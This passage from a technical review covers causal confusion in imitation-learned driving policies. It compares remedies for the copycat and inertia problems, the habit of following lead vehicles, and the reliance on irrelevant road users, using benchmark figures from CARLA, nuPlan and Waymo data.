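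The 2021 remedy by Wen and colleagues leaves the policy network unchanged but changes how much each recorded frame counts in training. A small network first learns to predict the expert's action from past actions alone, without images, which makes it a copycat. The method treats the frames where this network errs most as keyframes. In CARLA, Wen and colleagues gave the worst tenth of frames five times the weight of the rest.

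In the traffic-light example, suppose frame 61 counts five times and every other frame counts once, for a total weight of 104. The copier's error rises to 5/104, or 4.8 percent. The policy that uses the light misread two frames, so its error is 2/104, or 1.9 percent, and training now favors it.

Keyframe weighting raised the success rate from 33.0 to 43.4 percent with speed available, which only matched the single-image policy. Without speed, the rate rose from 25.7 to 36.8 percent. The gain depended on which frames received more weight, since three other ways of reweighting the data all did worse than no reweighting. One policy trained with too much weight on keyframes could not always stay in its lane. The method could also fail on recordings with erratic or mislabeled actions, because a model that copies the previous action cannot predict those either, so they would receive extra weight.

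**Priming.** *Fighting Fire with Fire* gives the network a better shortcut than copying the previous action. A first module receives only the newest frame and roughly predicts the action. The main network receives this prediction together with the full history. It could still copy the previous action, but training tends to settle on simple functions of the inputs, and using the prediction is simple because it is already close to the correct action.

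The paper illustrates the effect with two formulas that nearly agree for inputs between 0 and 1 and diverge between 1 and 2. A small network trained on the first range and tested on the second followed whichever formula matched its hint, even when the other formula had produced the training data. A hint can therefore mislead the network as well as help it.

In CARLA without a speed reading, a policy that saw only the newest frame completed 13.1 percent of routes, most often failing because it kept accelerating on straight roads. The primed policy, which took its hint from this kind of single-frame policy, still completed 49.3 percent, compared with 34.1 percent for plain cloning with history. When the researchers let the module that produces the hint see the full history, success fell to 37.1 percent, so the gain depended on basing the hint on the newest frame alone.

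**Predicting the change in action.** Chuang and colleagues also separate the newest frame from the history. One network, the memory module, receives the full history and is trained to predict the residual $a_t - a_{t-1}$, the difference between the current action and the last. A second network receives the newest frame and the memory module's features, and outputs the action. Training the second network does not change the memory module, so it cannot cause that module to supply the previous action.

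In the traffic-light example, the residual is zero in 99 frames and jumps in frame 61. Knowing that the driver was braking a moment ago does not help to predict that jump, but noticing the green light does. More formally, the aim is features $m_t$ that carry as much information as possible about the current action beyond what the previous action already gives, or

$$\max_{\phi}\ I_{\phi}(m_t;\, a_t \mid a_{t-1})$$

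where $\phi$ stands for the memory module's weights. This quantity is hard to compute, and training on the residual raises a lower bound on it.

### Results on the same routes

The table gives the percentage of NoCrash-Dense routes that each method completed. The last column combines results from *Fighting Fire with Fire* and Chuang and colleagues' paper, which report identical figures for the methods they share. The 2021 columns come from separate experiments, so comparisons are safest within a column.

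| Method | 2021, with speed | 2021, no speed | 2022, no speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest frame only | 42.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| History, plain cloning | 33.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| History dropout | 34.0 | 25.3 | 35.6 |
| Adversary | 35.7 | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| Keyframe weighting | 43.4 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Priming | not tested | not tested | 49.3 |
| Residual prediction | not tested | not tested | 52.0 |
| DAgger | 35.2 | 28.3 | 42.7 |

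In the last column, results for the same method typically varied by 2 to 8 points between training runs, so priming and residual prediction are too close to rank. Both did clearly better than plain cloning, and both beat DAgger even though it used 150,000 steps labeled by the expert. The best method still failed on almost half the routes, and it completed only 25.7 percent of routes in a town absent from the training data. Chuang and colleagues note that other systems score higher in CARLA. They kept an older base network to study copying separately from other improvements.

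Reducing the copying also exposed other faults. With plain cloning, 36 of 100 routes ended in a timeout, usually because the car had stopped and did not start again. Priming cut this to 12, but other failures, such as collisions, rose from about 30 to about 39, since a car that starts moving again has more chances to hit something.

All the CARLA results come from the same 100 hours of simulated driving and from variants of one base network, so they do not show whether copying fades in much larger networks trained on more data. The inequality suggests that it could, if scale makes a policy that relies on the road scene better at predicting the next action than one that copies the previous action.

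### Checking what the trained policies depend on

A higher success rate does not prove that a remedy worked by stopping the copying. When Chuang and colleagues trained the residual method's memory module to predict the previous action, the cue they wanted to remove, success fell only from 52.0 to 47.0 percent, still far above plain cloning. Much of the gain seems to come from giving the newest frame its own network, regardless of what the memory module learns.

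Their most direct test of copying changed the policy's input. They took recorded frames in which the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep going, then replaced every past image with a copy of the current one, so that the car appeared to be standing still. A policy that based its output on the road ahead should still have kept going, while one that copied the previous action should have stopped. The plain policy switched to stopping in 41 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent after keyframe weighting and 16 percent with residual prediction. The test may overstate the copying somewhat, because frozen images also make other vehicles look stationary, and a stationary car ahead can be a good reason to stop.

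Researchers also used interpretability tools, but only after they knew of the problem. *Fighting Fire with Fire* shows two scenes with activation maps, which mark the parts of an image where a network is most active. The plain policy's map was weak on a pedestrian and blank on a red light, while the primed policy's map highlighted both. This fits the copying explanation, but two scenes cannot show how often the policy copies, and low activity on a traffic light does not show which input the policy used instead.

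Chuang and colleagues also trained a probe to recover the previous action from each network's features. A higher error means that the features contain less information about it. The error was 0.048 for the plain policy, 0.050 with keyframe weighting and 0.075 with residual prediction. By this measure, keyframe weighting left almost all of the information in the features. But the policy depended on it less, since the rate at which frozen images made the policy stop fell by nearly half.

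## Failing to start again after a stop: the inertia problem

A policy can get stuck at a traffic light even if it receives only one image at a time. Most driving networks also receive the car's speed, and a speed of zero indicates that the car is stationary without past images. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained such policies in CARLA and found that some stopped and never set off again, which they called the inertia problem. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays still in the next frame, so low speed predicts that the driver will not accelerate.

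### From zero speed to no throttle

Zero speed and no throttle can be strongly correlated in driving data. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds. CARLA100, the dataset Codevilla and colleagues built, stores ten frames a second, so the wait produces 300 frames with zero speed and no throttle. When the light turns green, the driver presses the throttle, and the car takes two more frames to start rolling. The driver is pressing the throttle in only 2 of the 302 frames at zero speed.

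Codevilla and colleagues trained their networks to minimize the absolute error. If a network chose its throttle $\hat{a}$ from the speed $v$ alone, the choice with the lowest absolute error would be the median of what the driver did at that speed:

$$\hat{a}(v) = \operatorname{median}(a \mid v), \qquad \hat{a}(0) = 0$$

The median of 300 zeros and two positive numbers is zero, so the network would give no throttle from a standstill and be wrong in only two frames. A real network also receives the image as input, but learning to recognize the green light would lower its error only in those two frames.

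When the network drives, the error sustains itself:

1. The car stops at a red light and its speed reading falls to zero.
2. The light turns green. The image changes, but the speed reading does not.
3. The network relies on the speed reading and gives no throttle.
4. The car does not move, so the next reading is also zero, and the network gives no throttle again.

An open-loop test barely detects the fault, because the recorded speed starts to rise two frames after the driver presses the throttle, whatever the network predicts.

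### Counting stalls on the NoCrash benchmark

Codevilla and colleagues measured the problem on NoCrash, a benchmark introduced in the same paper. The policy drives 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. A run fails if the car collides above a set force or runs out of time, but running a red light does not end it. The training data came from one town in four kinds of weather, and the benchmark adds a second town and two new kinds of weather. A run counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still and the policy applied no throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out.

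In a comparison of policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of runs that failed through inertia rose with the amount of data, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. The effect was clearest in the new town in new weather with no traffic. The policy trained on 10 hours succeeded in 91 percent of those runs and timed out in 4 percent, while the one trained on 100 hours succeeded in 55 percent and timed out in 42 percent. The 100-hour policy crossed 78 percent of traffic lights on red, compared with 64 percent for the 10-hour policy, so it had not become more careful at lights.

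Codevilla and colleagues explain that the variety of the recordings grows more slowly than the number of ordinary frames. All 100 hours came from a town with 2.9 kilometers of road. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because ten times as much driving of the same kind should contain about the same proportion of frames in which the car is standing still, so the correlation between low speed and no throttle should not become stronger. Timeouts also did not rise everywhere; in the new town with familiar weather and no traffic, they fell from 13 to 8 percent. Perhaps the larger dataset led the network to overfit to the look of one town, so it recognized fewer cues to start moving elsewhere.

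Codevilla and colleagues counted cars that stood still in closed-loop tests and inferred the cause from the statistics of the recordings. A direct test would have been to change only a stalled car's speed reading and see whether the policy then pressed the throttle.

### Predicting the speed from the image

One remedy keeps the speed reading as an input but adds a second task to the training. An image network turns the image into a list of features. A control branch combines these features with the measured speed and outputs steering, throttle and brake. A speed branch receives only the image features and predicts the car's speed. Because both branches train the image network, its features come to include visual cues that go with speed, such as free road ahead, curves and the state of traffic lights. The control branch can then use these cues instead of the speed reading, although nothing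 prevents it from using the reading as before.

Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network with and without the speed branch on 10 hours of data. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Traffic | Familiar town and weather, without branch | Familiar town and weather, with branch | New town and weather, without branch | New town and weather, with branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
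| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

The speed branch helped most on the empty streets of the new town. In regular traffic there, the gain was no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the benchmark. These results are success rates, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from fewer stalls. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars that failed to restart. The full network, called CILRS, became a common baseline for later work.

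### Stalling without a speed reading

If the speed reading alone caused stalling, a policy without it would not stall. Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022) tested this in *TransFuser* with a planner that combines camera images and lidar from a single moment. Their standard version does not receive the car's speed. They also trained a version that does, and ran both with and without a rule that forces a stationary car to move.

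After the car has stood still for 55 seconds, which is longer than a red light should last, the controller sets a target speed of 4 meters per second for 1.5 seconds. This would be dangerous behind a stationary car, so a safety check cancels the movement if the lidar detects anything in a small area directly ahead.

The test routes averaged 1.5 kilometers, with as much traffic as CARLA allowed. The infraction score starts at 1 and falls with every collision or red light violation. The driving score combines the infraction score with the percentage of the route completed.

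| Speed as input | Creep rule | Route completed (%) | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 78.3 | 0.63 | 46.4 |
| No | Yes | 92.3 | 0.62 | 56.7 |
| Yes | No | 64.3 | 0.65 | 37.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.2 | 0.52 | 45.4 |

Adding a speed input made the planner complete less of its routes, as the 2019 explanation predicts. But the planner without a speed input must have been getting stuck too, because the creep rule raised its route completion by 14 points. It could not have worked out its speed from successive images, because it received input from only one moment at a time. Chitta and colleagues suggest that an imbalance in the training data may be a key cause of getting stuck. A single image can show a situation in which the expert usually waits, such as a queue of cars, and a planner could learn to stay put whenever it recognizes such a situation.

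The size of the speed effect is uncertain because the standard planner's driving score ranged from 49.5 to 56.7 over three training runs, and the table shows the best one. Still, the version with speed and the creep rule scored below the worst of the three.

The creep rule gets a car moving without changing what the network has learned. On a real road, a car that waited 55 seconds at a green light would already have caused trouble for the drivers behind it. Chitta and colleagues call the rule a simple solution and list finding a principled one among the main challenges for imitation-learned driving.

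### Training on the reasons for a stop

In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) kept speed as an input and trained the network on the reasons the expert had stopped. Their policy receives one image, the current speed, and its own previous steering, throttle and brake values. The speed and the previous action are both possible shortcuts.

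The network is a transformer, which uses attention to combine pieces of its input called tokens. There are 72 tokens for regions of the image and one state token for the speed and previous controls. The first stage updates the state token with information from the image and uses it to predict whether the car should stop or go. The second stage receives the updated token along with the image and outputs the controls. Training the first stage minimizes

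$$\mathcal{L}_{SG} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(|S_{TL} - \bar{S}_{TL}| + |S_P - \bar{S}_P| + |S_o - \bar{S}_o|\big)$$

The three predictions $S$ estimate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the expert is stopping for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle. The values with a bar are the correct answers, which CARLA100 contains because its expert is a program with known reasons for braking. Someone would have to add such labels to recordings of human drivers.

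Cultrera and colleagues also added random noise to the speed and previous controls during training to expose the network to more combinations of them. Without the noise, the success rate on the empty streets of the new town in new weather fell from 84 to 72 percent.

Using the 8-second criterion, they compared the policy with a single-stage version that had no stop/go training. In the familiar town and weather, the single-stage version stalled in 17 percent of runs on empty streets, 9 percent in regular traffic and 16 percent in dense traffic. The full version stalled in 1, 1 and 6 percent. In new weather, they report that stalls fell from 40 to 8 percent on empty streets, where no other car's movement could prompt a restart. Those two figures are doubtful, because only 28 percent of the single-stage version's runs there failed for any reason. The paper's breakdown of failures gives timeouts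 of 20 and 4 percent, which is still a large drop.

Removing the stop/go training from the full network lowered success in regular traffic from 90 to 56 percent. Replacing the car's state with random numbers, while keeping the stop/go training, lowered it to 50 percent. The speed and previous controls therefore helped once the network had also learned the reasons for stopping. In the new town and weather, though, the full policy did about as well as CILRS, with success rates of 84, 58 and 28 percent in the three levels of traffic, compared with 90, 56 and 24 percent for CILRS.

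### What the attention maps added

Cultrera and colleagues used attention maps to compare how much weight the second stage gave to the state token and the image. In their examples, it gave a lot of weight to the state token at a red light. When the light turned green and the car set off, it gave more weight to the image.

The attention maps cannot establish that the network relies on its own speed while it is stopped, though they may suggest it. By the second stage, the state token carries the first stage's stop/go decision as well as the speed and previous controls, so high attention to the token could reflect the use of any of these.

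Cultrera and colleagues also analyzed 50 runs in which the car still got stuck at a traffic light. They found the part of the image the network attended to most and searched the training images for parts with the most similar internal features. Among cars stuck at a green light, the closest matches contained a red light in 56 percent of cases, a pedestrian crossing in 18 percent and a vehicle in 3 percent. So in many of these runs, the network attended to the right place but represented a green light much as it represented red ones.

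Codevilla and colleagues had already measured the inertia problem by letting policies drive. The interpretability tools later showed that a car can meet the 8-second criterion for reasons other than reliance on speed, such as mistaking a green light for a red one. Better vision would help such a car, but weakening its reliance on speed would not. Some of the failures counted in 2019 may have been of this kind, particularly in the new town and weather. The evidence is still indirect, because similar features do not prove that misreading the light kept the car stopped. Editing the light in the image and measuring the throttle would test that.

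### Stalling and colliding

A policy that presses the throttle more readily stalls less often but has more chances to hit something. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures both failures together. Its Causal Imitative Model (CIM) takes its path from an existing planner, the Deep Imitative Model, and chooses the speed separately.

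To choose the speed, a network first compresses an overhead drawing of the surrounding vehicles into 128 numbers, each meant to describe a separate aspect of the scene. A statistical test then looks for numbers that are Granger causes of the car's speed. A variable $X$ is a Granger cause of $Y$ if knowing its past improves the prediction of $Y$'s future:

$$\sigma_Y(h \mid \Omega^t) < \sigma_Y(h \mid \Omega^t \setminus \{X^i\}_{i=0}^{t}) \quad \text{for some } h > 0$$

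Here $\sigma_Y$ is the mean squared error in predicting $Y$ $h$ steps ahead, and $\Omega^t$ is all the relevant information up to time $t$. The test identifies true causes only if the data include every variable that might influence the speed. Two of the 128 numbers passed the test. When Samsami and colleagues varied them and redrew the scene, one mainly moved the cars in front and behind, and the other changed the number of cars in front.

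A small network predicts the next speed from the last three values of these two numbers, and a controller applies throttle or brake to reach this target speed. Only the controller uses the car's measured speed, so a reading of zero does not directly lower the target. If the target is above zero, the controller presses the throttle.

Samsami and colleagues tested each model on 100 tasks per town. They counted a stall when the car barely moved for at least 15 seconds before the time limit, and a collision when it hit another car. The table gives percentages of tasks.

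| Model | Stalls, training town | Collisions, training town | Stalls, new town | Collisions, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0 | 71 | 0 | 71 |
| Deep Imitative Model | 40 | 25 | 30 | 44 |
| CIM | 6 | 14 | 7 | 31 |
| CIM using all 128 numbers | 4 | 18 | 4 | 38 |
| CIM without separated aspects | 77 | 4 | 68 | 12 |

The car that always drove at constant speed never stalled, but it crashed in 71 percent of tasks. The version whose 128 numbers did not describe separate aspects of the scene had the fewest collisions after training, but only because it hardly moved. CIM stalled and crashed less often than the planner that supplied its path.

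However, the search for causes does not explain the drop in stalls, because skipping it and using all 128 numbers gave slightly fewer stalls, though somewhat more collisions. Most of the improvement seems to come from choosing the speed based on the surrounding traffic. CIM also ignores traffic lights. Samsami and colleagues justify this by noting that in their busy towns there was usually a car in front at the lights. The experiment therefore does not cover the basic case of a car alone at a light that turns green.

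Other remedies also reduce inertia but make driving less safe. In Chitta and colleagues' experiment, the creep rule helped the planner that takes speed as an input complete more of its routes, but its infraction score fell from 0.65 to 0.52. Cultrera and colleagues suspect that the speed branch in CILRS overcompensates for inertia and so causes collisions.

A benchmark can even reward stalling. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) examines Bench2Drive's comfort score, which is the share of one-second segments in a drive without harsh movements. A car that drives for 20 seconds and then stands still for 80 scores at least 80 percent. Across eight models, the comfort score had a 0.97 correlation with time spent stationary, and the models that got stuck most often ranked as the most comfortable. Scoring comfort per meter driven instead reduced the correlation to 0.06.

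### Leaving speed out and putting it back

Some recent planners still omit the car's current speed from their inputs. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) left it out of *PlanT 2.0*, a planner that receives a list of nearby objects from the simulator instead of camera images, because they found in preliminary experiments that adding it did more harm than good. They attribute the harm to causal confusion but give no figures for the comparison.

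Without the car's speed as an input, the planner appears to use the speed limit as a substitute. When Gerstenecker and colleagues changed only the speed limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned braking changed as well. They warn that a car already moving slowly might stop braking, or even accelerate, to match the braking it learned for that limit. They suggest adding a separate detector for hazards that require braking, or restoring the speed input.

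Removing one motion signal can also lead a policy to rely on another. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes this in a drone policy that copied its last velocity command. When the researchers withheld the command, the policy used the measured velocity as a shortcut instead. One of their training recipes randomly drops information about the drone's state, following the past-motion dropout of Bansal and colleagues.

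*CausalVAD* (2026) keeps the speed input. Its developers set the reported speed to zero or to 100 meters per second and measured how well the car planned its path. They take the planner's robustness as evidence that it checks the reported speed against the scene. A planner that ignored speed would also be robust, so a second test is needed to show that correct speed information still helps. *CausalVAD* also uses "inertia" for reliance on past motion in general, and a moving car given a false speed of zero is in a different situation from a car stopped at a light that has turned green.

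A planner can drive well in closed loop even with a speed input. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, trained BevAD, a camera-based planner that receives ego status and learns only by imitation. It succeeded on 72.7 percent of Bench2Drive routes. They made several changes at once, including more training data and a compressed representation of the scene. In a separate comparison, masking and compressing the scene raised success from 36 to 57 percent, while the open-loop path error hardly changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 meters. They attribute this gain to weaker reliance on irrelevant visual details. The overall success rate does not separate stalls from other failures, so it is unclear from this rate whether BevAD has overcome the inertia problem or only makes up for it elsewhere.

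## Reliance on lead vehicles and on irrelevant road users

A driver in a queue at a red light has two reasons to stay stopped, the light and the car in front. In recorded driving, these two cues nearly always match, so a policy can learn to copy the car in front (the lead vehicle) without learning to respond to the light.

A lead vehicle is a true cause of braking, because the expert must avoid hitting it. Developers therefore cannot simply mask it, as they could the dashboard light, or the policy would crash into it. But a lead vehicle also stops at red lights, so a policy may learn to use it as a stand-in for the traffic light. A policy that relies only on the lead vehicle will run red lights when no vehicle is ahead.

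### Separating the light from the car in front

Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames at traffic lights. The light is red in 400 of them, and a stationary car is ahead in 380 of those. The light is green in the other 600, but in 10 of these the car ahead has not yet moved. The driver waits in 410 frames. A policy that waits only behind a stationary car is right in 980 frames and fails to wait in the other 20, where the light is red and no car is ahead. A policy that obeys only the light is right in 990 frames and drives into the car ahead in the other 10.

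Researchers could tell such policies apart by changing the light and the lead vehicle separately, either in recorded frames or in a simulator.

| Light | Car ahead | Correct action | Policy that follows the car ahead | Policy that obeys only the light | Policy that relies on its own low speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Stationary | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Red | Removed | Wait | Go | Wait | Wait |
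| Red | Moving off | Wait | Go | Wait | Wait |
| Green | Stationary | Wait | Wait | Go | Wait |
| Green | Removed | Go | Go | Go | Wait |

If a policy crosses the stop line on red once the lead car is gone, the lead car was holding it back. Rolling forward to the line is harmless, so the test should measure whether the planned path crosses it. A lead car that moves off on red, perhaps to make a permitted right turn, tests whether the policy treats another car's departure as a signal to go. A policy might respond correctly to a red light when it is first in line but still follow other cars through one. The green rows are controls. A policy that waits in all five rows may have the inertia problem, in which case its waiting at red lights is not evidence that it responds to them.

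With a camera-based policy, researchers could also edit the lead car's brake lights and leave its position and speed alone.

### Evidence that policies follow other cars

Cultrera and colleagues suggest that stalled cars in CARLA set off again when the traffic around them moved. They inferred this from their single-stage policy, whose reported stall rate in new weather was highest on empty streets. They argue that the traffic light is the only visible cue on an empty street, whereas in traffic a change in the distance to the car ahead can prompt a stalled car to set off. They did not test this by moving the other cars while keeping the light fixed.

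The results only partly support the idea that moving traffic frees stalled cars. The doubts about the 40 percent reported for empty streets also apply to the 20 percent for regular traffic and 22 percent for dense traffic, since all three are exactly twice the paper's timeout rates. In heavier traffic, more runs also ended in a collision before they could time out. Of the runs that did not end in a collision, 22 percent timed out on empty streets, 15 percent in regular traffic and 26 percent in dense traffic. If moving traffic freed stalled cars, this rate should also be lower in dense traffic than on empty streets, but it is higher. Even a car that did restart when its neighbors moved might have been responding to the light, which would have turned green for all of them.

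Other papers don't measure the problem but give plausible hypothetical examples of it. Cheng, Chen and Chen (2024), in *PLUTO*, write that a planner may slow down by mimicking nearby vehicles instead of responding to a red light. In a related example from *CausalVAD*, other cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, so a planner might slow down at empty intersections or react late to a braking car elsewhere. Researchers have tested Alpamayo-1.5, a newer model that also reasons in language, with a stopped lead car, but they were examining whether it brakes for a hazard it has described.

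### Teaching a planner that the lead vehicle matters

PLUTO, a planner trained on nuPlan, receives the positions, headings, speeds and sizes of nearby road users, along with a map and the state of the traffic lights. Its input doesn't include brake lights, so it can only use another car's motion as a cue.

To teach it which parts of a scene matter, Cheng and colleagues make two altered copies of each training scene. In the positive copy, the expert's recorded path is still a correct answer. In the negative copy, it may no longer be. The network's encoder turns the original and the two copies into lists of numbers $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$, and an extra term in the training loss pulls the first two together and pushes the third away:

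$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z, z^+)/\sigma)}{\exp(\text{sim}(z, z^+)/\sigma) + \exp(\text{sim}(z, z^-)/\sigma)}$$

The similarity, sim, runs from -1 to 1, and $\sigma$ is 0.1. If both copies are equally similar to the original, the loss is 0.69. If the negative copy's similarity is 0.4 lower than the positive copy's, the loss falls to 0.02.

For positive copies, Cheng and colleagues slightly disturb the ego vehicle's state or delete road users that do not interact with it. For negative copies, they delete all road users ahead of the ego vehicle, insert a lead vehicle in its path, delete the road users that do interact with it, or switch the traffic light. Because deleting the lead vehicle makes a negative copy, it teaches the planner that the lead vehicle matters, and the stated purpose is to prevent rear-end collisions. *CarPLAN* (2026), which presents a later planner,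 also lists this deletion among PLUTO's negative samples. But *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to stop the planner from relying on the lead vehicle.

This training could even strengthen the shortcut at red lights. If the lead vehicle were removed, the driver would still have to stop, so the recorded path would remain nearly right. The training nevertheless pushes the scenes with and without the lead vehicle apart, and Cheng and colleagues mention no exception for red lights. They switch the light only in scenes without a lead vehicle, so the extra loss never contrasts a red and a green light behind the same stationary car. To target the shortcut, they could have removed the lead vehicle from a red-light scene and used the result as a positive copy, with the path corrected to end at the stop line.

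They tested the six alterations only together, in closed loop on 280 nuPlan scenarios. The combination raised the overall score from 90.69 to 91.66 out of 100. Most of the gain came from comfort (94.33 to 96.39) and progress (89.86 to 91.30), while the collision score barely changed (97.57 to 97.59). The seven metrics they list do not include running a red light, so a planner that followed another car through a red light would lose points only if doing so also lowered its score on one of those metrics.

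Randomly hiding the ego vehicle's motion data during training produced a larger gain in the same series of tests, from 87.04 to 89.64. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had introduced that method with an earlier planner, PlanTF. The method addresses reliance on the ego vehicle's speed, not on other cars.

### Deleting road users who should not matter

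A lead vehicle affects the driver, even if a policy responds to it wrongly. Most other road users, such as cars parked across the street, do not, so deleting them from the scene should not change a good plan.

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *CausalAgents*, using human judgments of which road users matter. Their scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian that influenced the recording car's driving. The labelers were told to include anyone they were unsure about, and one labeler's mark was enough to count a road user as causal. Even so, only 13 percent of road users were causal on average. In a queue of five cars, the labelers were expected to mark only the one directly in front.

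The researchers then deleted all other road users from the scenes and gave the edited scenes to three motion forecasting models. Each model predicts six possible paths for the recording car, and its error is the average distance between the real path and the closest of the six.

| Model | Error, original scenes (m) | Error after deletion (m) | Average change per scene (m) | Change relative to original error |
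|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |

The average error rose by only 3 to 6 percent, because the deletions improved the forecast in many scenes and worsened it in others. The values in the last two columns are much larger because they count the size of each change regardless of its direction. The error changed little in most scenes but a lot in a few. In one, it rose from 0.28 to 4.17 meters because the model no longer predicted that the car would turn right.

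Not all of these changes are evidence of shortcuts. Deleting about 87 percent of the road users leaves unusually empty scenes, and a model may do badly on them because few such scenes were in its training data. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many non-causal road users as there were causal ones, the average change in error across models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 meters. Deleting the causal ones changed the error by 0.145 meters, nearly three times as much.

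When road users that the driver had ignored were deleted from the scene, some models predicted paths that did not follow the road layout. These models seemed to use other vehicles to work out where the road was, although they had a map. Relying on parked cars for this is fragile, but it is not necessarily an error in forecasting, where a model can use anything that helps predict the path. The study shows that forecasts depend on road users the driver ignored, but because the models did not drive, it does not show that this dependence would make a driving policy fail.

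Randomly deleting stationary road users during training made one version of MultiPath++ more accurate and more stable. Its error on the original scenes fell from 0.900 to 0.819 meters, and the average change after deletion fell from 0.226 to 0.183 meters. More training data also helped. *Learning Causally-Aware Representations of Multi-Agent Interactions* questions the notion of robustness used in *CausalAgents* and reports that recent models are already partially resilient to such deletions.

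### Removing one object at a time from SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues applied a similar test to an actual planner and replaced the human labelers with a geometric rule. They audited SparseDrive, a camera-based planner that represents each detected object as a query, a list of numbers that the planning part of the network uses. They defined an object's influence as how much the planned path changed when they set that object's query to zero and ran the planning part again.

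This intervention changes only the input to the planning part of the network. The camera images stay the same, so other queries may still contain information about the removed object.

The rule then scores whether object $i$ could physically affect the ego vehicle:

$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the detector's confidence that the object exists, and $\pi_i$ measures how much the object or its predicted motion overlaps the ego vehicle's driving corridor. The urgency $\tau_i$ rises toward 1 as a collision gets closer in time, and is zero for objects that are moving away or are stationary and off the path. The weight $\omega_i$ depends on object type and is higher for pedestrians and cyclists. An object with a score of at least 0.6 counts as causal, and one below 0.2 as spurious. With a weight of 1, a car detected in the corridor with 80 percent confidence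 scores 0.8, while a car parked well to the side scores 0.

Across 81 frames from nuScenes, removing a causal object changed SparseDrive's plan by 4.6 percent on average and removing a spurious one changed it by 0.5 percent, a ratio of 9.5. By this measure, SparseDrive mostly responds to the right objects. But removing the most influential spurious object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8 percent on average. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the planner sometimes relies on an irrelevant object as heavily as on a relevant one.

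That comparison is lopsided because it sets the largest of many values against an average. One breakdown has 64 causal objects and more than 3,000 spurious ones, or fewer than one causal object and about 40 spurious objects per frame. The largest of 40 small, noisy values can easily match an average much higher than their own average. It would be fairer to compare the most influential spurious object with the most influential causal object in the same frame.

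The ratio could also understate the problem because it compares single objects. There are about 50 spurious objects for each causal one, so many small influences could add up. Removing objects one at a time would miss a planner that slows down for a crowded roadside but not for any particular car. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose testing sets of objects in future work.

They also suppressed the objects that had high influence but low relevance and reran the planner. The average distance from the recorded path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 meters. They conclude that open-loop error barely reflects a planner's reliance on spurious objects. An equally simple explanation is that some of the suppressed objects were useful. The audit has no closed-loop test to distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also cleared the planner's memory before each frame, so it was not working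 as it would on the road.

### Geometry as a judge of relevance

One advantage of the rule over statistics from the recordings is that it scores a roadside mailbox near zero, however often drivers happened to brake near one. Guo and colleagues demonstrated this on 400 synthetic scenes with a simple planner that they built to brake for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, billboards. Of the objects their method flagged, 95 percent were real shortcuts, compared with 34 percent when they flagged objects by influence alone. However, they designed the scenes so that position largely determined relevance, and it does so less reliably on real streets.

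A careful driver slows down for a child standing still on the curb, or for a car in the next lane that has stopped at a crosswalk and might be hiding someone. Neither is in the ego vehicle's corridor or on a collision course, so the rule would score both near zero and classify a planner that slows down for them as confused. Even in the synthetic scenes, the method occasionally flagged a slow, distant car that was about to cut in. The factor $c_i$ also lowers the score when the detector is unsure. With a weight of 1, a cyclist directly ahead who is detected with 30 percent confidence cannot score above 0.3, although poor visibility does not make the cyclist less relevant.

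The human labelers in *CausalAgents* counted 13 percent of road users as causal, while the rule put fewer than 2 percent of SparseDrive's objects in that category. Some gap is expected because the datasets differ and the labelers judged 20 seconds at a time instead of a single frame. But the labelers were also told to include doubtful cases, and the rule leaves many of them out. High influence from an object with a low score is therefore a reason to look at the frame, but it does not prove that the policy relies on a shortcut.

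The rule also misses over-reliance on lead vehicles. The audit never flags an object that scores 0.6 or more, and a clearly detected car directly ahead normally scores that high. If SparseDrive ignored every red light and copied the car in front, the audit would count that car as a cause and flag no problem.

### Subtracting common context in CausalVAD

*CausalVAD* attempts to remove spurious associations during training. It starts from VAD, a planner that, like SparseDrive, represents road users and map elements as queries. The method has three steps:

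1. Run a trained VAD over the training data and collect its queries for objects, map elements and the predicted motion of road users.
2. Group similar queries and keep the average of each group. This gives 10 typical patterns for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for motion.
3. Train a new planner from scratch. At several points, small added modules estimate how much of a query the typical patterns can account for, and subtract part of it.

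For example, cars in a straight lane usually keep going straight. If the planner subtracts that pattern from its representation of a neighboring car, the remainder should include any sideways movement, which is the first sign that the car is cutting in.

The theoretical basis is backdoor adjustment, a standard way to remove the effect of a common cause $Z$ on the relation between a scene $S$ and a plan $Y$:

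$$P(Y \mid do(S)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid S, z)\,P(z)$$

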